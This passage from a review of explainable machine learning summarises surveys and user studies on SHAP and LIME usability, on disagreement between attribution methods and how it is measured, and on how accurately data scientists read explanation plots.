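| Model integration | 4 | 22 | 43 |
| Compatibility | 3 | 20 | 46 |
| Installation | 14 | 20 | 29 |
| Data transformation | 2 | 13 | 26 |
| Plotting | 1 | 12 | 33 |
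| Performance | 5 | 10 | 32 |

Disagreement is far ahead in the first column, but compatibility and integration are ahead of it in the last. Twenty-two people called disagreement extremely severe, while 14 called it mild or not severe at all. Some of those 14 may use only one method and so never see methods conflict. Opinions on installation were similarly split, perhaps because it takes some users a few minutes and stops others completely.

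Roy and colleagues explain the contrast as a sequence in which users first overcome the technical barriers and then discover that the explanations conflict. This is plausible for an individual, who can't compare two explanations before producing them. But the survey questioned each person once, and the paper doesn't report whether experienced users were more likely than beginners to choose disagreement. The forum history is also inconclusive. Sayyadnejad and colleagues found that plotting questions grew until they overtook questions about interpreting features, which would be surprising if users as a group were moving on from technical problems. But new users kept arriving, and their questions could hide a change in what experienced users worried about.

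Questions about disagreement between explanations may also be rare because they don't suit the forum. A programmer with an error message can post the code and expect a definite fix, but "LIME and SHAP disagree, which is right?" may have no definite answer. Yet only three of the 14 disagreement questions went unanswered, the lowest rate of any group, and five had an accepted answer. If the forum does deter people from asking such questions, it probably does so before they write them.

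A simpler explanation is that the forum count measures how often people sought help, while the survey measured which problems respondents felt affected them most. A data scientist might look up plotting commands every week and still consider conflicting explanations the bigger problem, because a wrong explanation may be harder to notice than a grey plot. Both results would then be correct without users having to pass through stages. Roy and colleagues also asked respondents which problems they had encountered, but they don't report the answers, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the forum.

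The survey respondents also differed from forum users. Half were academics or AI researchers, who are more likely than the average forum user to have read about disagreement between explanation methods. Thirteen respondents came through the researchers' contacts and referrals. Saumendu Roy had already published a paper on why explanation methods disagree, so some of those contacts may have shared that interest. The survey also listed disagreement as a category, whereas forum users have to notice the conflict themselves and think it worth asking about.

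Another survey shows the same emphasis on trust. In *PnPXAI*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 27 people with direct experience of explanation methods, recruited from five graduate research groups and one company. About 70% said explanations were hard to trust, and 51.9% said they were hard to understand. The technical difficulty of finding and applying methods again came last, at 48.1%.

### What practitioners want changed

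In Roy and colleagues' survey, 46.15% of respondents rated explanation tools difficult or very difficult to use, another 46.15% rated them somewhat difficult, and only 7.69% (four people) rated them easy. About two thirds of respondents had at least three years of experience in machine learning, and the survey excluded anyone who had never used an explanation method.

Respondents then rated twelve possible improvements. Better documentation and tutorials came first, with 55.77% strongly in favour and another 23.07% in favour. Clearer guidance on best practices followed, with 48.07% strongly in favour, then simpler setup (40.38%) and friendlier interfaces (38.46%). For each of four options, including simpler setup, the published percentages add up to more than 100, so their exact values are uncertain. The figures for documentation and best practices don't have this error.

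Documentation could prevent many of the problems on the forum. A table showing which SHAP explainer accepts which type of model would have helped the user with the stacked classifier. It would be less helpful to someone whose explanation methods give conflicting results. Of the twelve options, only the guidance on best practices might help users choose between methods or make them agree.

The survey asked respondents, in an open-ended question, what single change would make the tools more user-friendly. Twelve (23.1%) wanted easier use and installation, nine wanted better visualisation, and eight (15.4%) wanted the tools to deal with disagreement between explanation methods. Far more, 19, had called disagreement the problem that affected them most. The phrase "user-friendly" probably made people think of setup and interfaces, and some may have doubted that better software could resolve disagreement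 between methods.

### Have newer libraries and AI assistants helped?

SHAP's developers have fixed many of the faults that users describe. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) list support for NumPy 2 and the neural network library Keras 3 from June 2024, followed by a faster Kernel SHAP and corrections to several plots. In March 2025 the developers also fixed a fault that produced incorrect SHAP values for tree models with missing data under new versions of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. Affected users might not have noticed, because they would have received a plot and no error message.

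Updates also create new problems. The November 2025 release of SHAP dropped support for two older versions of Python. Its developers test it only with recent versions of the libraries it depends on and may not fix bugs that affect older versions, which is awkward for companies that can't easily upgrade. In March 2024 they changed the format of the results for models with several outputs. Code that takes the second item of the result used to get everyone's scores for the second class, but now gets the second person's scores for all classes.

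Kim and colleagues' library, PnPXAI, addresses compatibility more directly. It traces a neural network's structure, looks up which explanation methods work with that structure and type of data, runs them, and tunes their settings against a functional metric. In a survey of 31 people, average satisfaction with its four main features ranged from 3.94 to 4.13 out of 5, with the automatic recommendation of methods scoring highest. But participants judged it through an interface running on a standard image dataset, so the ratings don't show how well it works on people's own models. Kim and colleagues compared its features with those of five other libraries, but they didn't have people try the libraries side by side or measure the time it saved. PnPXAI recommended 14 methods for a model that detects liver tumours, and a developer who can easily run that many is more likely to see some of them conflict.

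AI coding assistants have changed where programmers take their questions. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from about 1.3 million in 2022 to 109,000 in 2025, and that there were 1,442 in the month of July 2026. A drop in questions about SHAP would therefore no longer show that it had become easier to use.

The simplest questions have declined most. The researcher Neha Sharma describes a study of 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, questions on familiar combinations of topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) found that basic questions fell from an average of 33.49% of posts before the release to about 6.7%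 three years after it. Neither study looked specifically at explanation tools. If the same pattern holds for these tools, people now take many of their questions about plot colours and failed installations to AI assistants, but fewer of those about fitting SHAP to an unusual model.

It is less clear whether assistants have made the tools easy to use. Roy and colleagues began their study more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, so their respondents could already have asked an assistant for help, yet nearly half still found the tools difficult or very difficult. Assistants have improved greatly since then, so that figure may be out of date. They have also begun to repair SHAP itself, whose developers credit Copilot and Claude with some of the recent changes. For users, the remaining risk is code that runs but gives the wrong result. An assistant trained on old forum answers may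 write code for SHAP's previous output format, and the user would have to notice that the scores belong to the wrong person or class.

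## What practitioners do when two methods disagree

In Roy and colleagues' survey, more people rated conflicting explanations "extremely severe" than any other problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed data scientists about it, measured how much six explanation methods conflict, and asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. Whether people choose sensibly depends partly on why the explanations conflict.

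### Why two correct calculations can conflict

Two methods can disagree even on a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a loan score rises by 2 points for every $1,000 of income and falls by 5 for every late payment, and the applicant earns $40,000 and has paid late once. The gradient method measures how fast the score changes as each feature increases, so it ranks late payments (−5) above income (+2). Gradient times input multiplies each of these numbers by the applicant's own value, so it ranks income (+80) above late payments (−5). Both rankings are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of one more unit, while gradient times input compares the applicant with someone who has no income and no late payments.

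That imaginary person is a baseline, and many other methods need one too. With SHAP, the same income counted as +20 against one reference group and −10 against another. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar dependence on the baseline in Integrated Gradients, which moves from a baseline to the actual input in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. For the same model and input, switching from a baseline of all zeros to one of average values can reverse the signs of most features' scores. Changing the baseline can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant, according to *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024).

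Methods also differ in how far from the input they evaluate the model. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, whose output rises quickly from 0 and then levels off. At $x = 1$ the output is about 0.993, but the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of about 0.034. The gradient method would rate the feature as nearly irrelevant, while Integrated Gradients, starting from $x = 0$, would attribute the whole 0.993 to it. LIME's result would depend on the width of its neighbourhood, because a wider one includes more of the steep part. Krishna and colleagues cite follow-up work led by Tessa Han, which showed that the popular methods all fit a linear approximation to the model but use different neighbourhoods and different measures of error.

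Methods can also disagree because they treat interactions between features differently. In the earlier example of a loan model with two features, income added 20 points by itself, withholding it from the complete model subtracted 30, and SHAP gave it 25. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) calls these the pure, full and partial effects, and shows that they can differ much more. Its example model includes the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. When $X_2$ is withheld, the positive and negative cases cancel out, so the pure effect of $X_1$ is zero. When $X_1$ is 2 and $X_2$ is 1, the full effect is 6 and SHAP would assign 3. One method could therefore leave $X_1$ out of its list while another ranks it first.

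Herbinger and colleagues identify correlation between features as the other main source of disagreement, because it makes the scores depend on how a method fills in missing features. In their example, $X_4$ tends to be high when $X_3$ is high, and the model uses both. Only some methods give $X_4$ credit for what it reveals about $X_3$.

A conflict between two methods therefore doesn't show that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey even argue that agreement between the gradient method and Kernel SHAP would be strange, since they calculate different quantities. This is mathematically right, but a practitioner usually has one question in mind, and a correct answer to a different question can mislead as badly as an error. Some conflicts do come from errors, such as running LIME with too few samples.

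### What data scientists count as disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists from three US companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two (88%) said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often run into disagreement between methods. Krishna and colleagues recruited the participants by emailing the companies' explainable machine learning groups, and all 25 used tools such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work, so these percentages probably don't hold for data scientists in general, many of whom may run only SHAP and never see a conflict.

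The interviewees described four kinds of disagreement. Twenty-one considered the set of top features, typically the top five to ten, the most critical information in an explanation, so they saw different sets as disagreement. Nineteen paid attention to whether a feature pushed the prediction up or down, 18 to the order of the top features, and 16 to the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

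One interviewee had seen two explanations of the same loan denial. In the first, a past bankruptcy counted towards the denial, and in the second it counted against the denial. The interviewee said the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. But the prediction was the same either way, and the second explanation could have been wrong. Someone who reasons like this may reject a good model because of a bad explanation, or accept a bad model because one of the tools produced a sensible explanation.

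Almost all the interviewees (24 of 25) thought the sizes of the scores were not directly comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues therefore ignored the sizes when they turned the interviews into metrics, except to decide which features rank highest. If $T_k(E)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-ranked features in explanation $E$, then

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(E_a) \cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

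The three stricter metrics also divide by $k$. Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts only those with the same position and sign.

Suppose two methods explain the same loan decision with these top-three lists:

| Position | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | income (+) | debt (−) |
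| 2 | debt (−) | income (+) |
| 3 | age (+) | tenure (+) |

Income and debt appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Each has the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is also 2/3. Neither has the same rank in both lists, so rank agreement and signed rank agreement are both 0.

Rank agreement is so strict that these two lists score 0, the same as two lists with no features in common. If income and debt have almost identical scores in both explanations, a tiny difference could swap them. Krishna and colleagues also tried a softer version that gives partial credit for nearby positions. Here, income and debt have each moved one place out of three, so each earns 2/3 of a point, and the total divided by three is 0.44.

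Two more metrics compare how the explanations rank any set of features the user chooses. One is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones. The other is the share of feature pairs ranked in the same order in both explanations.

### How much the methods conflict

Krishna and colleagues then applied these metrics to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients at points around the input. They used four datasets:

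- COMPAS, with seven features on 4,937 criminal defendants
- German Credit, with twenty features on 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, a collection of sentences from news articles, sorted by topic
- ImageNet, a collection of photographs of objects

The explanations were computed with enough samples that adding more would barely have changed them, so random variation between runs probably accounts for little of the disagreement.

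For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, which means the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Feature agreement looked better, but this is partly because COMPAS has few features. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of about 0.71. Krishna and colleagues treated anything below 0.75 as non-trivial disagreement, so a pair of methods could come close to that threshold by chance.

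The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed more. This pattern fits the mathematics. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both measure how steeply the model's output changes near the input, while the other two also account for how far the input is from a baseline. The disagreement therefore looks more like the result of measuring different things than of random error.

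Disagreement was often stronger for the neural network than for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may make different errors. But complex models also have more interactions and sharper curves, which can make even accurate methods disagree. The experiments measured only how much the explanations differed, so they can't separate these two possibilities.

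On news text, most pairs of explanation methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top eleven words. On images, agreement depended on what counted as a feature. The rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored whole regions of each image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels.

### Which explanation do people rely on?

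For the last part of the study, Krishna and colleagues recruited 13 graduate students or postdoctoral researchers and 12 data scientists or engineers in industry. Twelve of these 25 people had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network, plotted with scores for all seven features, and was told to assume that the model had correctly predicted a high risk. Participants rated how far the explanations in each pair agreed. Unless they saw complete agreement, they also chose between relying on one explanation, relying on the other, and "it depends".

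In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Krishna and colleagues selected the cases, so this figure doesn't estimate how often people see disagreement at work. They write that they chose cases with high disagreement, but according to their appendix, they chose those with the highest rank correlation, which would be the cases where the methods agreed most.

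Participants answered "it depends" 38% of the time. Otherwise they had clear favourites. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

| Reason for relying on one explanation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method is better in general, because of its theory, stability or more recent publication | 33% | Integrated Gradients is more rigorous than SmoothGrad |
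| The explanation fits intuition | 32% | Prior offences and length of stay ought to matter |
| LIME and SHAP suit data in tables | 23% | "I use LIME for structured data" |

Some of these reasons are better than others. A person who prefers Integrated Gradients because its scores add up to the change from the baseline is choosing it for a property they may need. A more recent publication date doesn't show whether a method suits the question, and the rule that SHAP is for tables doesn't help when SHAP and LIME disagree. Familiarity accounted for a quarter of the reasons people gave for choosing Kernel SHAP.

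Practitioners who use intuition to choose between explanations can miss problems in the model, just as they can when they use it to check a single explanation. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and thought this might reflect bias in the data. If the model did rely on age and race, anyone who chose the other explanation because it looked more sensible would have missed it.

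The study gave participants only two plots, short descriptions of the methods, and links to the original papers. They couldn't change an input to see how the model responded. Their choices show which rules people use when they can't run such tests, though they may be able to at work.

Krishna and colleagues also asked about everyday practice. Of the 19 people who had used explanation methods and answered, 14 said they encountered disagreement between methods in their work. Three of the other five said they hadn't really paid attention to it. Of the 14, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method or going by ease of implementation, good documentation, supporting theory or recent publication. Five had no clear way to decide, and one of them hoped that researchers would "provide some guidance". The other two proposed using a metric, such as a measure of fidelity to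 the model.

The study's most quoted result, that 86% used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, combines the first two groups. That is 12 of 14 people, although Krishna and colleagues sometimes present it as a share of all participants. The exact percentage means little with so few people, but the rules resemble the reasons that respondents gave Moshkovitz and colleagues for choosing a method in the first place. Many practitioners who run a second method may just end up using the one they already preferred.

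### Does agreement make explanations more faithful?

If two methods answer different questions, the user has to decide which question matters. Sarpong and Commey propose checks to run before reporting a conflict. The analyst should confirm that both methods use the same features and explain the same output, such as a probability or a raw score. The analyst should then compare the baselines and the treatment of missing features, and rerun each method with more samples or smaller steps to see how much of the gap is approximation error. A conflict counts as substantive only if it remains after these checks. The checks would resolve many conflicts, but a practitioner needs to understand both methods well to carry them out.

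Krishna and colleagues recommend defining the goal of the explanation and then choosing the method that best meets it. In Han's follow-up work, the goal is to approximate the model faithfully near an input, and the advice is to choose the method with the smallest error over the inputs of interest. Choosing this way is more principled than choosing by popularity, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that measures of faithfulness can conflict too.

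Other researchers try to make the explanations agree, but methods can agree because they share a flaw. LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the model on artificial inputs, many of which are unlike real cases. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this, using a model that discriminates on real data but not on the artificial inputs. Both tools could indicate that such a model doesn't use race, and a user who took their agreement as confirmation would be wrong.

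One way to produce agreement is to combine several explanations into one. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, score explanations from LIME, SHAP and a rule-based method called Anchor on complexity, faithfulness and stability. They use the scores to weight each method, then merge the feature rankings. In one version, a feature gets 1 point for first place, 1/4 for second and 1/9 for third, multiplied by the method's weight. With equal weights, income and debt in the top-three example would tie. If method A had a weight of 0.6 and method B 0.4, income would rank first with 0.70 points to debt's 0.55, and swapping the weights would put debt first. The order would therefore depend on the metrics used to set the weights, so the user would again have to choose between metrics.

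Chatterjee and colleagues tested their method on five datasets and report that it was robust across the three metrics. But their main goal was for the combined explanation to avoid the worst score on any metric, and an explanation can do that while being less faithful than the best of its components. They also judged the result with the same metrics they had used to set the weights, which favours the combined explanation. Most of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees considered the plus and minus signs critical, but the merged ranking drops them.

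*Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) extends aggregation to explanations of several models. This might help someone studying patterns in the data, since a pattern that several models rely on is less likely to be a quirk of one of them. It is less suitable for debugging, because the averaged explanation may not describe any of the models accurately.

Herbinger and colleagues' remedy has a better mathematical basis. Their algorithm divides the data into regions where interactions or correlations have less influence, then explains each region separately. In their example, it would split the data by whether $X_2$ is 1 or −1. The pure, partial and full effects of $X_1$ are all $3X_1$ in the first region and all $-3X_1$ in the second. The user learns that $X_1$ has opposite effects in the two regions, which an average effect of zero had hidden.

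This adds information, but it doesn't show that agreement generally makes explanations more faithful. The algorithm chooses regions by how closely the explanations match, so it would produce more agreement whether or not the explanations became more accurate. It also compares each case only with others in its region, so a loan officer who wants to compare an applicant with all applicants would still face the original conflict.

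An earlier paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes changing the model itself. Developers would control the amount of disagreement during training to get a model on which explanation methods agree more. Such a model may be easier to explain, but the agreement isn't evidence about the model it replaced. A second method also becomes less useful as a check, because the developer has trained the model to make the two agree.

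## Do data scientists read the output correctly?

A practitioner who runs only one method never sees methods conflict, but still has to read its plots correctly. Kaur and colleagues tested whether data scientists can do this by watching 11 of them work with a model and then surveying 197. Each participant used either InterpretML, which draws the curves of an additive model designed to be readable, or SHAP, which explained a model made of many decision trees. Both models predicted from 1994 US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and were about equally accurate (90.7% and 90.4%).

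Both tools draw three kinds of plot. A local plot shows how far each feature pushed one person's prediction up or down. A feature plot shows how the score of a single feature, such as age, changes with the feature's value. A global plot ranks the features by the average size of their scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. A long bar for age therefore means that age moves predictions a lot, but doesn't show in which direction.

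### Six problems in an hour's work

For the hands-on study, Kaur and colleagues recruited 11 people at a large technology company. Six used the additive model and five used SHAP, and each received a printed tutorial. Participants could explore the data and the plots in a notebook before answering questions. Six of the questions were about problems that other data scientists had described in interviews.

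| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work today, after adjusting for inflation | 10 |
| Too few cases for debugging | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| Badly filled missing values | Changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38 | 4 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 |
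| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |

Participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a wish for more tests, earned credit. Yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

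The average of 2.5 probably overstates how much people learned from the plots, because a sensible person could doubt a decades-old model without looking at a plot. For the four faults hidden in the data, the table lists 11 detections out of a possible 44, an average of one per person. But everyone in this study had a tool, so we can't tell whether the same people would have found more or fewer faults without one.

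### The spike at 38

To read the output correctly, data scientists have to recognize the effect of the changed ages. Suppose 1,000 people in a dataset are 38, and 300 of them are high earners. If someone relabels another 1,000 high earners as 38, the share of high earners at that age jumps from 30% to 65%. A model trained on this data will learn to predict high earnings far more often at 38 than at 37 or 39. Analysts can accidentally cause the same fault by filling in missing ages with the average when those ages belong mostly to one group.

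With either tool, the plot of age showed a spike at 38, and it was faithful because the model had learned that spike. Readers still had to ask why one year of age should matter so much. One participant saw that 38 had the highest positive influence and admitted not knowing why, but decided that it made sense because the plot clearly showed it. Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded "All's good!" with a confidence of 7 out of 7. The test used the same altered ages, so its agreement with SHAP couldn't reveal that the ages were wrong.

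Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others largely gave up on the tools. One of them lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores, and wanted to go back and check every answer.

The same sceptic noticed that the plots had different axis ranges. Many participants missed this and misjudged how much each feature contributed. In a later user study of LIME and SHAP, *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight SHAP users complained that inconsistent scales had misled them, because SHAP drew long bars even where every feature contributed little, and that finding the real contributions took extra time. These eight had scored higher than others on the relevant task, so people who complain about a plot may be those who read it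 carefully.

### What the survey of 197 added

The survey used the same data and models, but respondents saw prepared plots and the results of common exploration commands instead of a working notebook. Kaur and colleagues recruited them through company mailing lists and social media, and randomly assigned each person to the additive model or SHAP. About half of each group saw normal plots. To test whether people would notice nonsense, the researchers showed the others global and local plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

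Participants answered four multiple-choice questions that tested how accurately they read the plots, such as which feature was third most important. Users of the additive model answered more questions correctly than SHAP users did, felt more confident in their understanding, and reported less mental effort. However, the tools explained different models, so the difference may not be entirely due to the plots. Scrambling the names had no detectable effect on accuracy, which is unsurprising because people can find the third-longest bar whether or not its label is right.

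Scrambling the explanations reduced respondents' confidence that the model was reasonable, more so with the additive model than with SHAP, so they weren't simply reassured by seeing a chart. But their confidence that the explanations were reasonable didn't differ detectably between groups. They should have doubted the explanations, since the researchers hadn't changed the models, but they apparently blamed the model for the implausible plots. At work, someone who made this mistake might spend days retraining a model that didn't need it.

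The doubts also had little effect on what people said they would do. Few respondents in any group mentioned being suspicious of the data, the model or the tool, and scrambling had no detectable effect on how ready they thought the model was to deploy. Overall, 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds leaned towards deploying it.

Respondents' comments show how easily people can make up a reason for what they see. One respondent with normal SHAP plots thought the model correctly expected widowed people to earn more because they were more likely to inherit assets. Another, who had scrambled plots, listed the features that indicated a high income and said they made sense. But a high rating didn't always mean blind trust. One respondent would "deploy it and see if it works", which sounds more like a trial than a final approval. Respondents also faced no consequences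 if they were wrong.

### Few people could say what the score meant

Every plot had an axis for the score. For a yes-or-no prediction like this one, the scores are normally in log-odds, and adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7. A score of +1 therefore raises a 25% chance of high income to about 48%, but raises a 90% chance only to about 96%. A reader who takes the score for a change in percentage points, or for the prediction itself, will misjudge the feature's effect.

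Kaur and colleagues asked respondents to describe the axes in their own words and sorted the descriptions of the score axis into four levels.

| Description of the score axis | Local plot | Feature plot | Global plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Partly accurate | 16.4% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Repeated the axis title | 23.4% | 43% | 48.2% |
| Did not understand | 54.6% | 47.6% | 48% |

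People in the bottom row often thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true labels in the data. Some respondents also expected the tools to do things that no such tool could, such as automatically checking a dataset for social bias.

The third row is harder to interpret, because someone who writes "SHAP value" may not know what a SHAP value is, or may not want to write a definition near the end of a 44-minute survey. Even if everyone in that row knew the answer, about half of the descriptions would still be wrong. The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of people out of 197 (four people would be 2.0%), so some respondents may have skipped the question.

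A person can rank the features on a local plot by comparing bar lengths, without a full definition of what the bars measure. But they need that definition to tell a loan applicant how much a late payment mattered.

### Was it simply overconfidence?

Survey respondents who were more confident in their understanding also tended to read the plots more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a substantial relationship, though it leaves about three quarters of the variation in accuracy unexplained. It doesn't fit the conclusion that data scientists misunderstand these plots without realising it.

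Confidence can correlate with performance even if people as a group are overconfident. If every student in a class overestimates their exam mark by 20 points, the most confident students are still the best ones. The correlation also concerns the four multiple-choice questions, which a person can answer without being able to define the score or spot a fault in the data.

Respondents who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, also read the plots more accurately. More experienced respondents and more accurate readers rated the model as less ready for deployment. This is encouraging, because the data contained planted faults that warranted caution.

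Kaur and colleagues describe this as a tension between knowledge and social influences such as confidence in the tools, but some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They call the correlation between experience and confidence in the explanations strong, although it is only −0.17 and accounts for about 3% of the variation. The correlation between experience and confidence in the model is −0.27, which accounts for about 7%. They also hadn't planned these analyses in advance, which makes chance findings more likely. Individuals also varied a good deal. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in scrambled plots.

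### Closer to a repeat: a bank in the Netherlands

For the master's thesis *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, Baghele (2021) ran a version of the hands-on study with ten data scientists at the bank ING. Five used SHAP and five used the additive model. The data described applicants for credit secured on their homes, and the model predicted whether they would repay within two years. Baghele kept most of the original problems and added two, one about outliers and one about understanding the axes.

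Participants noticed about two of the seven problems on average, similar to the earlier result. But nine of the ten noticed the equivalent of the age-38 spike, compared with four of 11 before. To create this spike, Baghele had replaced the average age of an applicant's credit accounts with 78 months for one in ten of the good borrowers. One participant proposed removing the cases around the spike and refitting the model to see whether the feature still mattered, which is a good way to investigate it.

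The feature may explain part of the difference. Most people already have an explanation for why income peaks in middle age, but few have one for accounts that are exactly 78 months old. Participants also talked through their answers with an interviewer, and Baghele gave credit to anyone who only said what they would investigate. With 10 people in one study and 11 in the other, differences between individuals could matter as much as any of these factors.

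The bank's data scientists were also more reluctant to deploy the model. They rated its readiness at 2.85 out of 7, even though they rated their confidence in understanding the explanations at 4.91. Some thought the model wasn't accurate enough, and some wanted to ask the business side whether the explanations made sense.

### Did ready-made plots make people less accurate?

The largest follow-up, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 119 machine learning practitioners to five groups. All of them worked with the income data, including the spike at 38, and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group received no ready-made explanations, providing the comparison that the earlier studies lacked. Two groups received plots from the additive model or SHAP, and two received interactive tools made by Microsoft and Google.

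| Group | Correct answers | Minutes spent on the questions | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.65 | 4.16 |
| Additive-model plots | 44.2% | 3.90 | 3.29 |
| SHAP plots | 42.4% | 4.63 | 3.49 |
| Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard | 40.9% | 3.25 | 4.47 |
| Google's What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.64 | 4.72 |

The group without ready-made explanations did better than the other groups by about 15 to 18 percentage points. They could still get explanations, but had to write code, follow a link or open a hint. Kaur and colleagues argue that the plots encouraged people to settle for an answer that looked good enough. In one question, participants saw a local plot with the prediction hidden and had to say what the model had predicted. A careful reader would add up the bars and find that the positive ones outweighed the negative ones. A tempting wrong answer relied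 only on the large negative bar for the intercept, the model's starting value before it adds any features.

The SHAP group scored only slightly better than chance. Two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%, or about 50 correct answers out of 125. The group gave 53. Kaur and colleagues cite the many "plausible" answers as evidence that people settled for a good-enough option. But three of the five options counted as plausible, so guessing would give 60%, and the SHAP group chose them 55% of the time. These results could mean that people misread the plots or that many hardly read them.

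A similar study gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *From Curiosity to Caution* that they advertised on Reddit and LinkedIn and received 400 responses with high scores on a test of AI knowledge. In interviews, however, most of these people knew less than their scores implied and were using generative AI during the study. The researchers discarded that round and recruited again through more trusted channels. The 2024 experiment had also advertised on Reddit and other social media, and offered a $25 gift card. Random assignment should spread careless participants evenly across the groups, but some may have abandoned the version that required coding, which would raise that group's average. The 2020 survey also recruited partly through social media, but its researchers removed 56 of 253 responses, mostly for repeated or meaningless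 text.

In the 2024 results, people who were more confident in their answers were slightly less accurate, with a correlation of −0.25. This appears to reverse the earlier finding on confidence, but the two figures measure different things. The 2020 figure relates confidence in understanding the plots to accuracy in reading them, whereas the 2024 questions required people to draw conclusions about the data and the model. The 2024 figure also pools all five groups, and the group without ready-made explanations was both the most accurate and less confident than the others. This difference between groups could by itself produce a negative correlation, even if more confident people were no less accurate within each group.

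Experience made little difference this time. People who had spent more hours with explanation tools were somewhat less likely to choose the answer that only looked right on the plot, but they were no less likely to settle for a good-enough answer overall. As before, participants who thought the data contained errors tended to answer more questions correctly.

### Good readers who were unsure of the calculation

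Naqvi and colleagues got much better scores from their second group of recruits. They watched 23 data scientists use SHAP on Titanic passenger data, then asked them ten multiple-choice questions. The 11 novices answered 80.9% correctly and the 12 experts 74.2%. That gap is less than one question, too small to show that novices read SHAP better. Both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Participants were between 21 and 30 years old and most had a master's degree, so the "experts" were early in their careers.

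These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024 because the questions and data were different, but they suggest that data scientists can answer most questions about SHAP plots when they pay close attention. The participants had passed an interview about their knowledge, received a tutorial, and thought aloud while a researcher watched. Novices went through the plots one by one and returned to them before answering, while experts skimmed and relied more on their own analysis. Some novices misread the more complicated plots at first but became more accurate during the session.

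Many experts still didn't know what the scores meant. One wondered whether a value of −0.86 was a slope, meaning the effect of one more unit of the feature. It isn't, but this expert knew what information was missing and wouldn't base decisions on the scores without it. Several other experts saw signs of bias in the plots and distrusted SHAP because of them, although the problem lay in the data or the model. This is the reverse of the mistake in the 2020 survey, where people blamed the model for scrambled plots. Only two experts correctly separated the tool from what it was describing.

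### Can AI-written text make the plots clearer?

If the plots are hard to read, a language model could explain them in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people respond to such text. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can interpret images, seven explanation plots and background information about each. These included SHAP and LIME plots and a heatmap of a faulty circuit board. For each plot, the model wrote a short text on what the AI system did, how to read the plot, and what it showed.

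The 128 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and were not practitioners. Truss and colleagues excluded anyone with a doctorate to avoid specialists. Each participant saw all seven plots twice, once with the text and once without, in random order. After each plot they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model worked and one about trusting its prediction.

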